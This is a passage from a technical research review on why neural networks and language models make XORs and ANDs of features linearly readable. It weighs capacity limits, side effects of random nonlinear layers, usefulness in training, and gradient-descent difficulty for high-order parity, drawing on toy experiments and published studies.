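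The size of the layer in Universal AND also excludes the readout weights. In the example, each of the 499,500 probes averages its own group of about 115 neurons, which adds up to 57 million nonzero weights. A researcher who trains a probe supplies these weights from outside the network, but for a later layer to use a particular AND, the network itself has to contain the weights that select it. A layer can therefore make far more combinations readable than the rest of the network can use.

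This could explain why Marks found readable XORs with no apparent use. Hänni and colleagues support this explanation by showing that suitable random networks make pairwise ANDs readable too. It also means his probes do not measure how much capacity the model devotes to combinations.

### What limited capacity leaves unexplained

Limited capacity is a good explanation for why a layer does not make XORs of all orders exactly readable, at least when many patterns of features occur. It doesn't explain well why a network would stop at pairs, because Adler and Shavit's bound limits the number of combinations regardless of how many features each one includes. The same 18 million outputs would cover all triples of about 475 features. Limited capacity also doesn't rule out individual high-order combinations, since computing any one of them takes only a chain of two-way XORs.

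The bounds also treat all combinations of the same order alike. They do not predict which functions a network will omit when it has too few neurons, or explain why it would compute "first name Michael and last name Jordan" but not the AND of two unrelated features. A model with 1,000 sparse features and a width of 5,120 has room to store both.

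## Combinations that appear as a side effect

Each nonlinear step in a network mixes the features it receives, which can make a combination readable even if it doesn't improve the network's performance. This is the side-effect explanation for the XORs that Marks found. The discussion of his post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), includes several versions of this explanation, which differ in how much they depend on what the network has learned. Under Shah's decay postulate, these side effects weaken as the XOR includes more features, perhaps from three features onward.

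### Random nonlinear layers

In the simplest case, a combination can appear without any learning. If a layer applies enough random nonlinear functions to a and b, some weighted sum of the results may come close to their XOR. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tried this with artificial vectors whose coordinates were all 1 or −1, treating each coordinate as a feature. He passed the vectors through ten randomly weighted ReLU blocks, each of which added its output to its input. He could not recover the XOR of two features with probes until he built each vector from many copies of a shorter one, so that every feature occupied many coordinates.

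The number of XORs relative to the layer's dimensions explains the difference. XORs of independent features that are each true half the time are uncorrelated with one another, so the total variance that linear probes on a layer with d activations can explain across all XORs is at most the variance of d XORs. Suppose the vectors and the layer each have 1,000 dimensions. With 1,000 separate features, there are 499,500 pairs, and linear probes can explain on average at most 0.2% of the variance of each XOR. With 20 features copied 50 times each, there are only 190 pairs, and the layer has more than enough dimensions for all of them. Roger noted that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often store features redundantly, but perhaps not redundantly enough for this effect.

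### Features that alter each other

A commenter called Hoagy proposed that a network writes a feature slightly differently when another feature is present. If r and t are the directions for a and b, and δ is the systematic change when both are true, the activations contain

a r + b t + ab δ

The last term is a direction for a AND b, which is enough to make a XOR b readable too. No part of the network has to be dedicated to computing either combination.

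Hoagy's main example was attention, which a language model uses to copy information from earlier words to the current one. An attention head divides a fixed total among the earlier words in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. Suppose a head gives "Alice" and "not" a score of 2 each and every other word a score of 0. If there are ten earlier words and only one of the two is present, that word receives 45% of the attention. If both are present, each receives 32%.

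This competition is not sufficient by itself. If the head were the only source of both features, each would weaken along its own direction, and the four possible inputs would still form a four-sided figure in a plane, with the true cases of XOR at opposite corners. But if other heads also write "Alice" and "not" along their own directions, only the shared head's contribution shrinks, so the change points out of the plane, as δ must. Hoagy expected something similar in neurons that respond to both features.

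Under the hypothesis, δ is small compared with r and t, so an XOR probe should have a narrow margin. Hoagy also suspected that XORs would become easier to read when a network has to compute more features with the same resources. He suggested testing this on a small artificial task with clearly separate features, where their XORs aren't useful, or in a network with handwritten weights.

### Weak signals from many useful features

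Marks thought the most likely version was that the network computes many other useful features, and some of these happen to carry information about a AND b. A feature such as "someone is denying a claim about herself" might respond a little more to "Alice" and "not" together than its responses to the separate words would suggest. A probe could add up many of these small extra responses. Features that correlate only with "Alice" or only with "not" would not help, since the probe can already read both.

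The number of features this takes depends on the strength of the hints. If m features each have a correlation ρ with the XOR, and their remaining variation is independent, a probe that adds them up reaches 99% accuracy when

m ≈ 5.4 (1 − ρ²) / ρ²

A correlation of 0.3 requires about 55 features, and a correlation of 0.1 requires about 540. Real features share much of their variation, which would raise these numbers. Marks found it surprising that so many features, or such informative ones, would track a combination as arbitrary as "Alice" and "not". He preferred this version mainly because he liked the others less.

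### Why a random layer makes every AND readable

Hänni and colleagues studied one ReLU layer with no biases and with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. They proved that if the features are sparse, meaning at most a fixed number are true at once, then with overwhelming probability linear readouts can recover the AND of every pair. The error is on the order of 1/√d for a layer of width d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the width roughly halves the error. Every neuron in this layer has a random weight for every feature, whereas in their Universal-AND construction each neuron connects to only a small random subset of the features.

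To read a AND b, the proof sorts the neurons by the signs of their weights for a and b. The readout adds the outputs of neurons where the signs agree and subtracts the outputs of neurons where they differ. With weights drawn from the standard normal distribution and no other feature true, the average outputs are:

| True features | Signs agree | Signs differ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
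| Only a | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

When only a is true, the sign of the weight for b makes no difference. When both are true, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so neurons whose two weights have the same sign have a higher average output than neurons whose weights have opposite signs. Dividing the difference between the two averages by 0.47 gives a readout close to 1 when both a and b are true and close to 0 otherwise.

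In a layer of 5,120 neurons with two true features, the typical error of this readout is about 0.05, so a threshold of 1/2 almost never fails. Other true features add noise to every neuron and also shrink the difference, so the guarantee requires few features to be true at once. In Roger's vectors with no copies, by contrast, about half of the features were "true" on each input.

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, an earlier and longer version of this work, applies the idea to XOR. Any boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs, so a layer that makes the necessary ANDs readable also makes the function readable. The XOR of two features a and b is a + b − 2ab, so its error is at most twice the error of the AND plus the errors of the two features.

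In a preliminary experiment, Mendel and his coauthors trained small networks to output either all pairwise ANDs or all pairwise XORs. They then gave the first layer new random weights, froze it and retrained only the readouts. The errors were similarly small, but the researchers called this weak evidence because they had no clear standard for an acceptable error.

### A trained circuit with four classes of neuron

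A trained layer might be quite different from a random one. To find out, Adam Newgas trained a toy network in *Compressed Computation* to output the ANDs of all pairs of 100 features, exactly three of which were true on each input. In most runs, the network had 1,000 ReLU neurons for 4,950 pairs. Because most ANDs are false on any input, he weighted the loss so that the three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two true features, counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

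The trained input weights took on only two values per neuron, one positive and one negative. Typical values were 0.1 for about three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, so the average was close to zero. Which features received which value looked random. For any two features a and b, the neurons therefore fall into four classes:

- Class A has the positive weight for both features and contains about 56% of the neurons.
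- Class B1 has the positive weight for a and the negative weight for b, and contains about 19%.
- Class B2 has the negative weight for a and the positive weight for b, and also contains about 19%.
- Class C has the negative weight for both and contains about 6%.

With a bias of 0.05, and leaving aside the other features, the neurons give these outputs:

| a | b | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
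| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of them can produce any truth table. If each letter stands for the average output of its class, then

a AND b = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C

a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

a XOR b = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

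Training rewarded the network only for ANDs, but the same neurons make XOR readable.

These formulas also show why XOR needs larger readout weights. In the sum a + b − 2(a AND b), the contributions of class A cancel. The readout must rely on the other 44% of the neurons and puts its largest weight on class C, the smallest class, so it averages out noise over fewer neurons. Most methods for training probes penalize the sum of squared weights, so they favor the basic feature. Newgas notes that, for some proportions of positive and negative weights, penalizing the sum of absolute weights can reverse this preference.

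The size of this preference follows from the table. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on inputs where b is always false. Among the probes that output 0 for "neither" and 1 for "only a", the one with the smallest squared weights computes

0.93 a + 0.07 (a XOR b) + 0.41 b

The XOR barely affects this probe. The larger risk is b itself, which raises the output to 0.48 when a is false, just below a threshold of 0.5. The directions for a and b overlap, and nothing in the training data penalized the probe for this overlap.

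Every neuron in the trained network contributed to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own, because averaging over all neurons reduces noise and weight decay favors many small weights over a few large ones. In an approximate calculation, the variance of the error grows as s²/d, where s is the number of true features and d is the number of neurons. With ten or more true features, training often failed to find the circuit, and some networks output roughly 0.4(a + b) instead of the AND of a and b.

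When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readouts, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and the loss was only a constant factor worse. Training the first layer therefore improved a property that random weights already had. He also suggested that a network with two unrelated sets of ANDs to compute would spread both over all its neurons. Readouts could then combine a feature from one set with a feature from the other, which would explain odd XORs such as "true" XOR "banana". He knew of no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

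### How quickly side effects fade

The decay postulate can be derived for a random neuron. Let N features be independent and true half the time, with xᵢ = 1 for true and −1 for false. In this coding the XOR of several features is, up to a sign, their product. The neuron computes

y = ReLU(z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

and its random weights have an average square of 1/N, which gives z a variance of 1. The coefficient of an XOR is the average of y times the product of its features, taken over all inputs. The size of the coefficient measures the XOR's salience, and its square is the part of the neuron's variance that the XOR accounts for.

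ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is a weighted sum in which feature 1 has a coefficient of w₁/2. The mean square of this coefficient is 1/(4N).

The second half, |z|/2, produces the XORs. For features 1 and 2, the coefficient is a quarter of

y(1, 1) − y(1, −1) − y(−1, 1) + y(−1, −1)

averaged over the other features. ReLU is straight on either side of zero, so the four terms cancel whenever z has the same sign in all four cases. They leave a remainder only when the other features add up to nearly zero, so that changing features 1 and 2 moves z across the bend. For large N, the sum of the other features follows a bell curve whose height at zero is 1/√(2π), and the coefficient works out to w₁w₂/√(2π). Its average square is 1/(2πN²).

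Each further feature brings another small weight into the product. For four features the average square is about 1/(2πN⁴). With N = 100, the results are:

| Order | Average squared coefficient | Salience relative to a basic feature | Number of XORs | Share of the neuron's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic features) | 0.0025 | 1 | 100 | about 73% |
| 2 | 0.000016 | 1/12.5 | 4,950 | about 23% |
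| 3 | 0 | 0 | 161,700 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1/1,250 | 3,921,225 | about 2% |

Pairs as a group account for almost a quarter of the variance, but each pair's share is tiny.

Odd orders above one vanish because of a symmetry. Flipping the sign of every feature turns z into −z and leaves |z| unchanged, but it reverses the sign of any product of an odd number of features. Such a product is therefore uncorrelated with |z|, and the other half of ReLU, z/2, contains only single features.

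This zero is exact only if the neuron has no bias. If the bias equals one standard deviation of z, the average squared coefficient is about 6 × 10⁻⁶ for pairs and 6 × 10⁻⁸ for triples. Coding false as 0 instead of −1 has a similar effect, because it shifts z by a constant that differs from neuron to neuron. A second random layer also produces three-way XORs, because the first layer's outputs are never negative, so their average acts as a bias. In that second layer, pairs are about 10 times less salient than basic features, and triples about 130 times less. Real networks should therefore contain faint XORs of odd order, and the decay is smoother than in the table.

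Yang and Salman's *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) treats the general case of very wide random networks. It uses a kernel, which is the average product of a random network's outputs on two inputs. For the neuron above, the kernel depends only on t, the share of features on which the inputs agree minus the share on which they differ:

K(t) = 1/(2π) + t/4 + t²/(4π) + t⁴/(48π) + …

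The XORs are the eigenfunctions of this kernel, and the eigenvalue for each order is the average squared coefficient. The term t/4 gives 1/(4N) for the first order, and t²/(4π) gives 1/(2πN²) for the second. The kernel has no t³ term, which corresponds to the missing third order. Yang and Salman proved that for fully connected networks of any depth, the eigenvalues never increase from one even order to the next or from one odd order to the next. This is a weak form of the decay postulate, because it allows an odd order to have a larger eigenvalue than the even order below it.

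The dimension count also applies to XORs that appear as a side effect in trained networks. A layer of width 5,120 could in principle make all 4,950 pairwise XORs of 100 balanced, independent features readable. But linear readouts can explain, on average, at most 3.2% of the variance of each three-way XOR and 0.13% of each four-way XOR. These limits correspond to accuracies of about 57% and 51% if the errors are roughly normally distributed. Training can concentrate the available dimensions on a few XORs, but there is no reason to expect this when the XORs are a side effect. The postulate therefore seems sound for Hoagy's and Marks's versions too, as long as nothing favors particular combinations.

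The decay is weaker when features are sparse and false features have the value 0. False features then add nothing to z, so the decay depends on the number of true features instead of N. With ten other features true, the direction for a pairwise AND in a random layer is about a quarter as long as the direction for a basic feature, regardless of the total number of features.

### What the shuffled network rules out

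Marks rejected the simplest version of the side-effect explanation because XORs disappeared when he shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" in the shuffled network, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two did not exceed the 75% that a probe can reach without an XOR feature. The loss of the XOR of "not" and "true" is not evidence against the explanation, because probes could no longer read truth either, so the network could not have produced that XOR as a side effect.

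The calculation for a random neuron suggests a better reply, that the XOR may have been present but faint enough to be easily missed. A pair's coefficient contains the product of two weights, so as the features contribute less to z, it shrinks much faster than their own coefficients do. In a shuffled network, information about "Alice" and "not" reaches the final period mixed with information about all the other words, including cities and countries that vary from one statement to the next. If each feature accounts for 1% of the variance of z, the XOR is as faint as in the table for N = 100. Marks tested his probe on only about 600 statements, few enough that chance alone moves an accuracy of 75% by almost two percentage points.

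The control shows that random mixing cannot explain the nearly perfect accuracy in the trained model. It does not rule out Hoagy's and Marks's versions, since both depend on computations that the shuffling destroyed. A trained network may also copy "Alice" and "not" to many heads and neurons, which would provide the redundancy that made XORs readable in Roger's experiment.

### Predictions about order, depth and salience

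If XORs of unrelated features are side effects, XORs of three features should be much harder to read than XORs of two, even when all the individual features are equally easy to read. The gap should widen as more of the other features vary in the test texts. XORs should therefore be easiest to read in short, uniform statements. This fits the weaker result on Amazon reviews, though differences between the models could also explain it.

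An XOR's strength should also scale with the product of its parts' strengths. "Not" and "Alice" were far more salient in Marks's data than a typical feature. If they accounted for 20% and 10% of the variance of a random neuron's z, their XOR would be only two to three times less salient than "Alice", so it is unsurprising that it appears only a few principal components later. The XOR of two features that each explain a tiny part of the variance should be barely readable.

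Depth should make these combinations more salient, because each nonlinear step adds new mixtures of features. In the random layers above, a pair's salience relative to a basic feature rose from 1/12.5 after one layer to about 1/10 after two. The XORs that appeared only in the last layer of Pythia-70m are consistent with this, but one small model is weak evidence, and training could strengthen or remove XORs at any layer.

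Side effects cannot easily explain an XOR that is as salient as its parts. Even if a and b were the only features that varied, a single random layer without biases would make their XOR only about 60% as salient as either of them. More random layers would narrow this gap, but any other varying feature would widen it again. Yet Bürger and colleagues found an XOR of truth and negation that was nearly as salient as truth, but no comparably strong XOR of truth and language. Mixing that treats all features alike would not produce this difference between negation and language.

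## Combinations that lower the training loss

Usefulness can explain why the XOR of truth and negation is strong but there is no comparable XOR of truth and language. A model needs the XOR of truth and negation to judge "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", but translating the sentence into German does not change whether it is true. If this explanation is right, training builds a combination when it improves predictions by more than its parts do separately, and does so often enough to justify the neurons and weights it uses.

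### What a combination adds to its parts

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the scores determine the words' probabilities. Scores work like logarithms, so adding to a word's score multiplies its odds. For a yes-or-no prediction from two features a and b, a model without their combination can use only

score = w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

while a model with the conjunction can add a fourth term, w₃ab. The gain from the conjunction is the difference between the lowest average losses that the two models can reach. In bits, giving the right answer a probability of q costs −log₂ q. The XOR of a and b has the same gain as their AND, because the identity a + b − 2ab turns one into the other. For a combination of three features, the comparison is with a model that already has the three features and their pairwise ANDs.

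When two features are independent given the answer, learning their conjunction does not lower the loss below what the separate features achieve. Suppose half of all movie reviews are positive, and the words "great" and "moving" each appear in 20% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones, independently of each other within each group. A review with both words is then 25 times as likely to be positive as negative. A model that adds one score per word can reproduce this ratio exactly, so the conjunction does not lower the loss further, even though it picks out the reviews most likely to be positive.

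For "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan", the parts do not suffice. Suppose texts mention basketball with these probabilities:

| | Neither name | Only Michael | Only Jordan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 1% | 2% | 2% | 90% |
| Prediction from separate scores | 1% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Each name alone doubles the odds, so the separate scores quadruple them for the full name. Adding a conjunction lowers the loss by up to 3.7 bits on each text with the full name. The reduction is somewhat smaller in practice, because training would raise the separate scores if there were no conjunction. If one text in 10,000 contains the full name, the average loss falls by at most 0.00037 bits per text.

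A combination lowers the loss most when its features are uninformative individually. In Marks's statements about cities, neither the presence of the word "not" nor whether the city is in the named country indicates whether the statement is true. A model with only these two features has to guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit per statement. Adding their XOR reduces that loss to zero.

### Rare combinations

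Learning a combination can lower the training loss by at most the bits it saves per use multiplied by how often it matters. If features are independent and each is true on 1% of inputs, a combination becomes 100 times rarer with each added feature. The table's last column gives the expected number of occurrences in 300 billion tokens, roughly the amount used to train the Pythia language models.

| Conjunction of | Frequency | Occurrences in training |
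|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 1 in 10,000 | 30 million |
| 3 features | 1 in a million | 300,000 |
| 5 features | 1 in 10 billion | 30 |

The same limit applies to XORs. A two-way XOR differs from the sum of its features only when both are true, and a three-way XOR differs from a weighted sum of its features and their pairwise ANDs only when all three features are true.

High-order conjunctions are still common as a group. With 1,000 such features, an average input makes about 50 pairs, 166 triples and 825 five-way conjunctions true. But the ones that are true differ on almost every input, so a network would have to compute a huge number of them to benefit regularly. Adding a feature to a conjunction makes it true 100 times less often, so it lowers the average loss 100 times less if it helps equally each time it is true. It also takes no less computation. A network with limited capacity should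 therefore compute helpful pairs before equally helpful triples. Usefulness could thus explain a steep decline after pairs, but not a complete stop. This does not apply to features that are true half the time, since three of those are all true on one input in eight.

Correlations between features can make high-order conjunctions far more common. If the first of five features is true on 1% of inputs, and each further feature is true in half of the cases where all the previous ones are, then all five are true on one input in 1,600. That is about six million times as often as if the features were independent and each true on 1% of inputs. Features that belong to one topic, such as a sport and its players, tournaments and vocabulary, could be correlated in this way.

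The best candidates for a conjunction are features that often occur together but also occur apart, as first and last names do. If b is true whenever a is, then "a AND b" is the same as a. If a and b are never true together, as with "in French" and "in German" for a single sentence, then "a AND b" is never true. In a tightly correlated group, a few features already identify most of the cases where all of them are true, so adding the rest to the conjunction helps little.

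### Learning XORs in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this reasoning into a general theory of learning. It assumes that knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta, and that networks learn the most useful quanta first. If all quanta take the same number of parameters, the size of a network determines how many it learns.

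"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its theory on multitask sparse parity, a task made of XORs. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which three task bits the network must XOR together. Every XOR is equally complex and equally useful when it is needed, so the 500 subtasks differ mainly in frequency. In the main experiment, the most common subtask applies to about 35% of examples and the rarest to about one in 17,000. At most 500 of the 161,700 possible three-way XORs of the task bits ever lower the loss.

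Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then fell sharply. Networks with more neurons or more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. A subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn, although the researchers had expected ten times as long.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that how quickly the loss falls on this task depends on the settings of the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. With the best settings, the rates tended to lie between the predictions of the quantization model and a rival model. The order of learning is therefore better supported than the formula for its speed.

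Averaging the loss smooths out these separate steps. In a related task, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that the fall in the overall loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single subtask. A language model whose loss declines smoothly could still be learning combinations one at a time.

Evidence from language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found some tokens on which the loss dropped abruptly at one size. On most tokens the loss fell at several sizes, which suggests that several pieces of knowledge contribute to each prediction. Unlike in the toy task, the losses did not separate into two groups, learned and unlearned.

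### High-order XORs built from useful parts

In that task, learning one XOR does not help with learning another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds composite subtasks. Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit is assigned four task bits of its own. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the XOR of its four task bits, and if all four are on, the answer is the XOR of all 16 assigned bits.

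Forty networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, were trained on equal shares of the four simple subtasks and the composite one, a 16-way XOR. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite subtask, typically within the first 200 million. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it within the same number of examples.

The 16-way XOR was more useful in the second experiment, where it decided every example instead of one in five, so its average gain per example was five times as large. Usefulness is therefore not enough for a combination to be learned, and gradient descent has particular difficulty finding a high-order XOR directly. With the simple subtasks, computing four-way XORs lowers the loss, and the next layer then only has to compute an XOR of four values.

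Depth helped, as this account predicts. With a single hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite subtask, and they took much longer. These networks have no second hidden layer to combine finished XORs, so their success suggests that mixed data also helps in some other way. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. In principle, though, a network can learn combinations of very high order if every intermediate step also lowers the loss.

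### Training on chosen conjunctions

Conjunctions show more directly which combinations a network selects. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. They divided the inputs into eight random pairs, and the correct output was "yes" if both inputs in at least one pair were true. The correct output therefore depended on only eight of the 120 possible pairs.

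In trained networks, the two inputs in a pair had almost identical weights into the neurons that pushed the output toward "yes". Adler and colleagues identified the pairs by matching each input with the one whose weights, ignoring signs, were most similar to its own. When networks had enough training data to learn the task, this simple method almost always recovered the whole formula. The networks spread each AND over several shared neurons, although they had enough neurons to give each AND its own.

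The neurons that pushed the output toward "no" responded instead when one member of a pair was true without the other, which Adler and colleagues describe as essentially an XOR. This XOR lowers the loss because it is evidence that the conjunction is false. A combination can therefore be useful inside a network even if no answer depends on it directly.

A second set of experiments used conjunctions of four features out of 32. The output was "yes" if any of 2 to 64 chosen conjunctions was true, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In each case, errors began when the number of conjunctions reached roughly the number of neurons.

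A count of the available weights explains why. About half of the neurons push toward "yes", and each of these has positive weights for about half of the 32 inputs, which gives 8j positive weights in a layer of j neurons. A neuron needs positive weights for all four of a conjunction's inputs to detect it this way, so the layer has room for about 2j such patterns, or 2j/k for each of k conjunctions. Errors appeared when the average fell below 1.5 to 2 patterns per conjunction, which happens when k is close to j. Conjunctions of two features can share weights more easily, and Adler and colleagues report that networks could learn many more of those.

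This limit is far stricter than the theoretical bound of about n²/log n pairwise ANDs for n neurons. The networks may have missed better arrangements, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they concern different tasks and orders. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks had another method to use once these patterns ran out.

The researchers also made the conjunctions much more common than they would have been by chance. They built half of the examples to satisfy a chosen conjunction, so with 32 conjunctions, each was true on at least 1 in 64 examples. If they had instead made four to six random inputs true in each example, a given conjunction would have been true on about 1 in 5,000.

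The weighted loss in *Compressed Computation* offset the effect of rarity in another way. A given pair was true on only one input in 1,650, but true pairs contributed a third of the expected loss. Newgas justified this by treating the output as a stand-in for a larger network that needs many boolean operations. The circuit he found therefore shows how a network computes pairwise ANDs when they strongly affect the loss, but it is weaker evidence that computing all of them would lower the loss on ordinary training data.

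### Which functions a network drops

When a network has more useful functions to compute than neurons, it could compute some well and ignore the rest, or approximate all of them. Researchers have studied this choice with 50 neurons and 100 target functions. Each function takes a single feature and replaces negative values with zero, so the experiments do not involve combinations of features. They still show how the training loss determines what a network leaves out.

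Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that such a network did better than a baseline that computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50, which seemed to show that the network computed more functions than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage arose because the design accidentally mixed other inputs into the target values. The advantage disappeared without this mixing, and a network trained with the mixing returned to the baseline as soon as they continued its training on clean targets.

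In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used clean targets and changed the loss. Each feature was nonzero on 2% of inputs. Under squared error, the network computed half of the functions and dropped the rest. When they raised the errors to the power of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, the network spread its errors almost evenly across the functions. The standard deviation of the error across functions fell from about the size of the average error to only 3% to 5% of it.

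As a simplified example, suppose a network can either compute half of the functions perfectly and miss the others by 1, or miss all of them by the same smaller amount. With squared error, the even spread has the lower loss only if that amount is below 0.71. The threshold rises to 0.84 for the fourth power and 0.92 for the eighth. Higher powers give large errors more weight, so accepting many small errors to avoid a few large ones is more likely to lower the loss.

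With the fourth power, the network represented each feature with a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activation values for one feature onto the neurons of another feature's code. The strongest output then switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. But the outputs were systematically too small. Shi and colleagues put the average slope of the outputs at about 0.81 instead of 1, so the network computed all 100 functions only approximately.

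Chance differences in the initial weights presumably determine which half of the 100 functions a network drops under squared error, since all the functions were equally frequent and equally useful. If the same holds for combinations, a network could lack one combination and have another that is no more useful. These experiments did not test the loss that language models train on, which is the logarithm of the probability they give to the right word.

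### Computing combinations in advance

The usefulness explanation does not easily account for pairs such as "true" and "banana", whose XOR does not seem to help with any prediction. Marks suggested that early layers might compute many XORs in advance because they lack information about which ones will be useful in later layers. The writer Gwern Branwen started from the same premise but suggested that early layers compute many arbitrary functions of the input, and that later layers select the few that suit the current text. He compared this to reservoir computing, in which a fixed random network produces many functions of its input and training adjusts only the final readout.

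Sharing neurons makes this idea more plausible. A combination that helps on one text in a million lowers the loss too little to justify its own neuron. But if 5,120 shared neurons make all 499,500 pairwise ANDs of 1,000 features readable, their combined gains only have to justify one layer. This is harder for higher-order combinations, because a layer of this kind needs far more neurons to make triples readable, and each triple is also rarer. Someone replying to Gwern questioned his starting point, since attention gives even the first layers access to all earlier words.

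Gwern's hypothesis leads to several predictions:

- XORs without a clear use should disappear as a model approaches perfect prediction.
- Training that favors sparse networks should remove them, and so should distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.
- Deleting them should make a model worse at learning new tasks, either from further training or from examples in its input.
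- Models that compress what they have read into a running summary should compute fewer of them.

Testing the third prediction would distinguish speculation from side effects, because deleting a side effect should not harm learning. No known study has tested any of these predictions on XORs in a language model.

The closest evidence comes from Michaud and colleagues, who trained networks on two families of XORs and then tried to keep only one. When they deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first family, the second often partly survived, and a little more training restored some of its accuracy. They then continued training on only the first family's composite XOR, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero together. This let them delete more neurons and permanently remove the second family. The result fits the prediction about sparse training, but earlier training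 had rewarded both families, so neither was speculative.

### Do natural tasks need high-order combinations?

The simplest form of the usefulness explanation is that high-order combinations are missing because natural tasks do not need them. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick made a case for this in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017). In physics, they pointed out, the logarithm of a probability is often a polynomial of low degree, typically two to four, and each variable usually interacts directly with only a few others. For yes-or-no features, a polynomial of degree four is a weighted sum of conjunctions of at most four features. If the scores a language model needs had this form, conjunctions of five or more features would have no gain.

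Physical laws describe all the relevant variables, but a network's inputs include only some of them, and the unobserved ones can create high-order combinations of the observed features. Suppose an unobserved yes-or-no cause affects many features. Averaging over its two values adds a term log(1 + e^z) to the logarithm of the probability, where z is a weighted sum of the features. This term contains combinations of every order, even though the cause interacts with each feature separately. The network doesn't have to compute each combination, however, because log(1 + e^z) is almost the same function as ReLU, so a single neuron can approximate the whole term.

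Tomaso Poggio and his colleagues argue more broadly that functions worth learning break down into steps that each take only a few inputs, a property known as compositional sparsity. A deep network that follows these steps can be small, while a network with one hidden layer may need exponentially many neurons. Poggio later argued that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has this structure.

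That generality makes the claim less useful for predicting which combinations networks learn. The XOR of 1,000 features is also compositionally sparse, because it breaks down into 999 steps with two inputs each. The XOR of 16 bits is too, but none of the 40 networks trained only on that function learned it. A small network can compute a function that breaks down into small steps, but it learns those steps much more easily when each one lowers the loss before the others are in place.

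## Why gradient descent misses most high-order XORs

Gradient descent adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a high-order XOR, this direction contains almost no information about which features are involved, so a network large enough to represent a useful XOR can still fail to learn it.

### The first gradient step

Suppose a network has to predict the XOR of k out of N independent features, each true half the time. With features coded as 1 for true and −1 for false, the label y is the product of the k relevant features, up to a sign. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) calculated how much the first gradient step reveals about which features are relevant in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their simplest case is a single neuron, ReLU(z), where z is the sum of all N features. The loss is −y times the neuron's output, so it falls when the output rises for y = 1 or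 drops for y = −1.

ReLU has a slope of 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. The first step therefore changes the weight of feature i in proportion to

gᵢ = average of y · xᵢ · A

where A is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If feature i is relevant, y already contains xᵢ as a factor. Since xᵢ² = 1, the two cancel, and y · xᵢ is the XOR of the other k − 1 relevant features. If feature i is irrelevant, y · xᵢ is an XOR of k + 1 features.

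The neuron is active when more features are true than false, so A is a majority vote of the N features. Flipping one feature changes the result with a probability of only about 0.8/√N, so A correlates weakly with any one feature. Its correlation with an XOR of j features shrinks roughly as N^(−j/2), much as in the random neurons discussed earlier. The signal is therefore on the order of N^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant weight and N^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one.

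Training estimates these averages from a limited number of examples. Each example contributes 1, −1 or 0, so an average over B examples has a random error of at most about 0.7/√B. The signal exceeds this error only when B is at least on the order of N^(k−1).

The neuron needs a bias to get a signal from XORs of odd order above one. Without a bias, their signal vanishes because of the same symmetry that hides them in a random neuron with no bias. The table uses 50 features and, for k = 3, a neuron that is active only when z exceeds 7, about one standard deviation above zero.

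| Order k | Possible XORs | Signal, relevant weight | Signal, irrelevant weight | Examples for the relevant signal to equal the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.056 | 0.001 | about 160 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | about 6,600 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | about 93 million |

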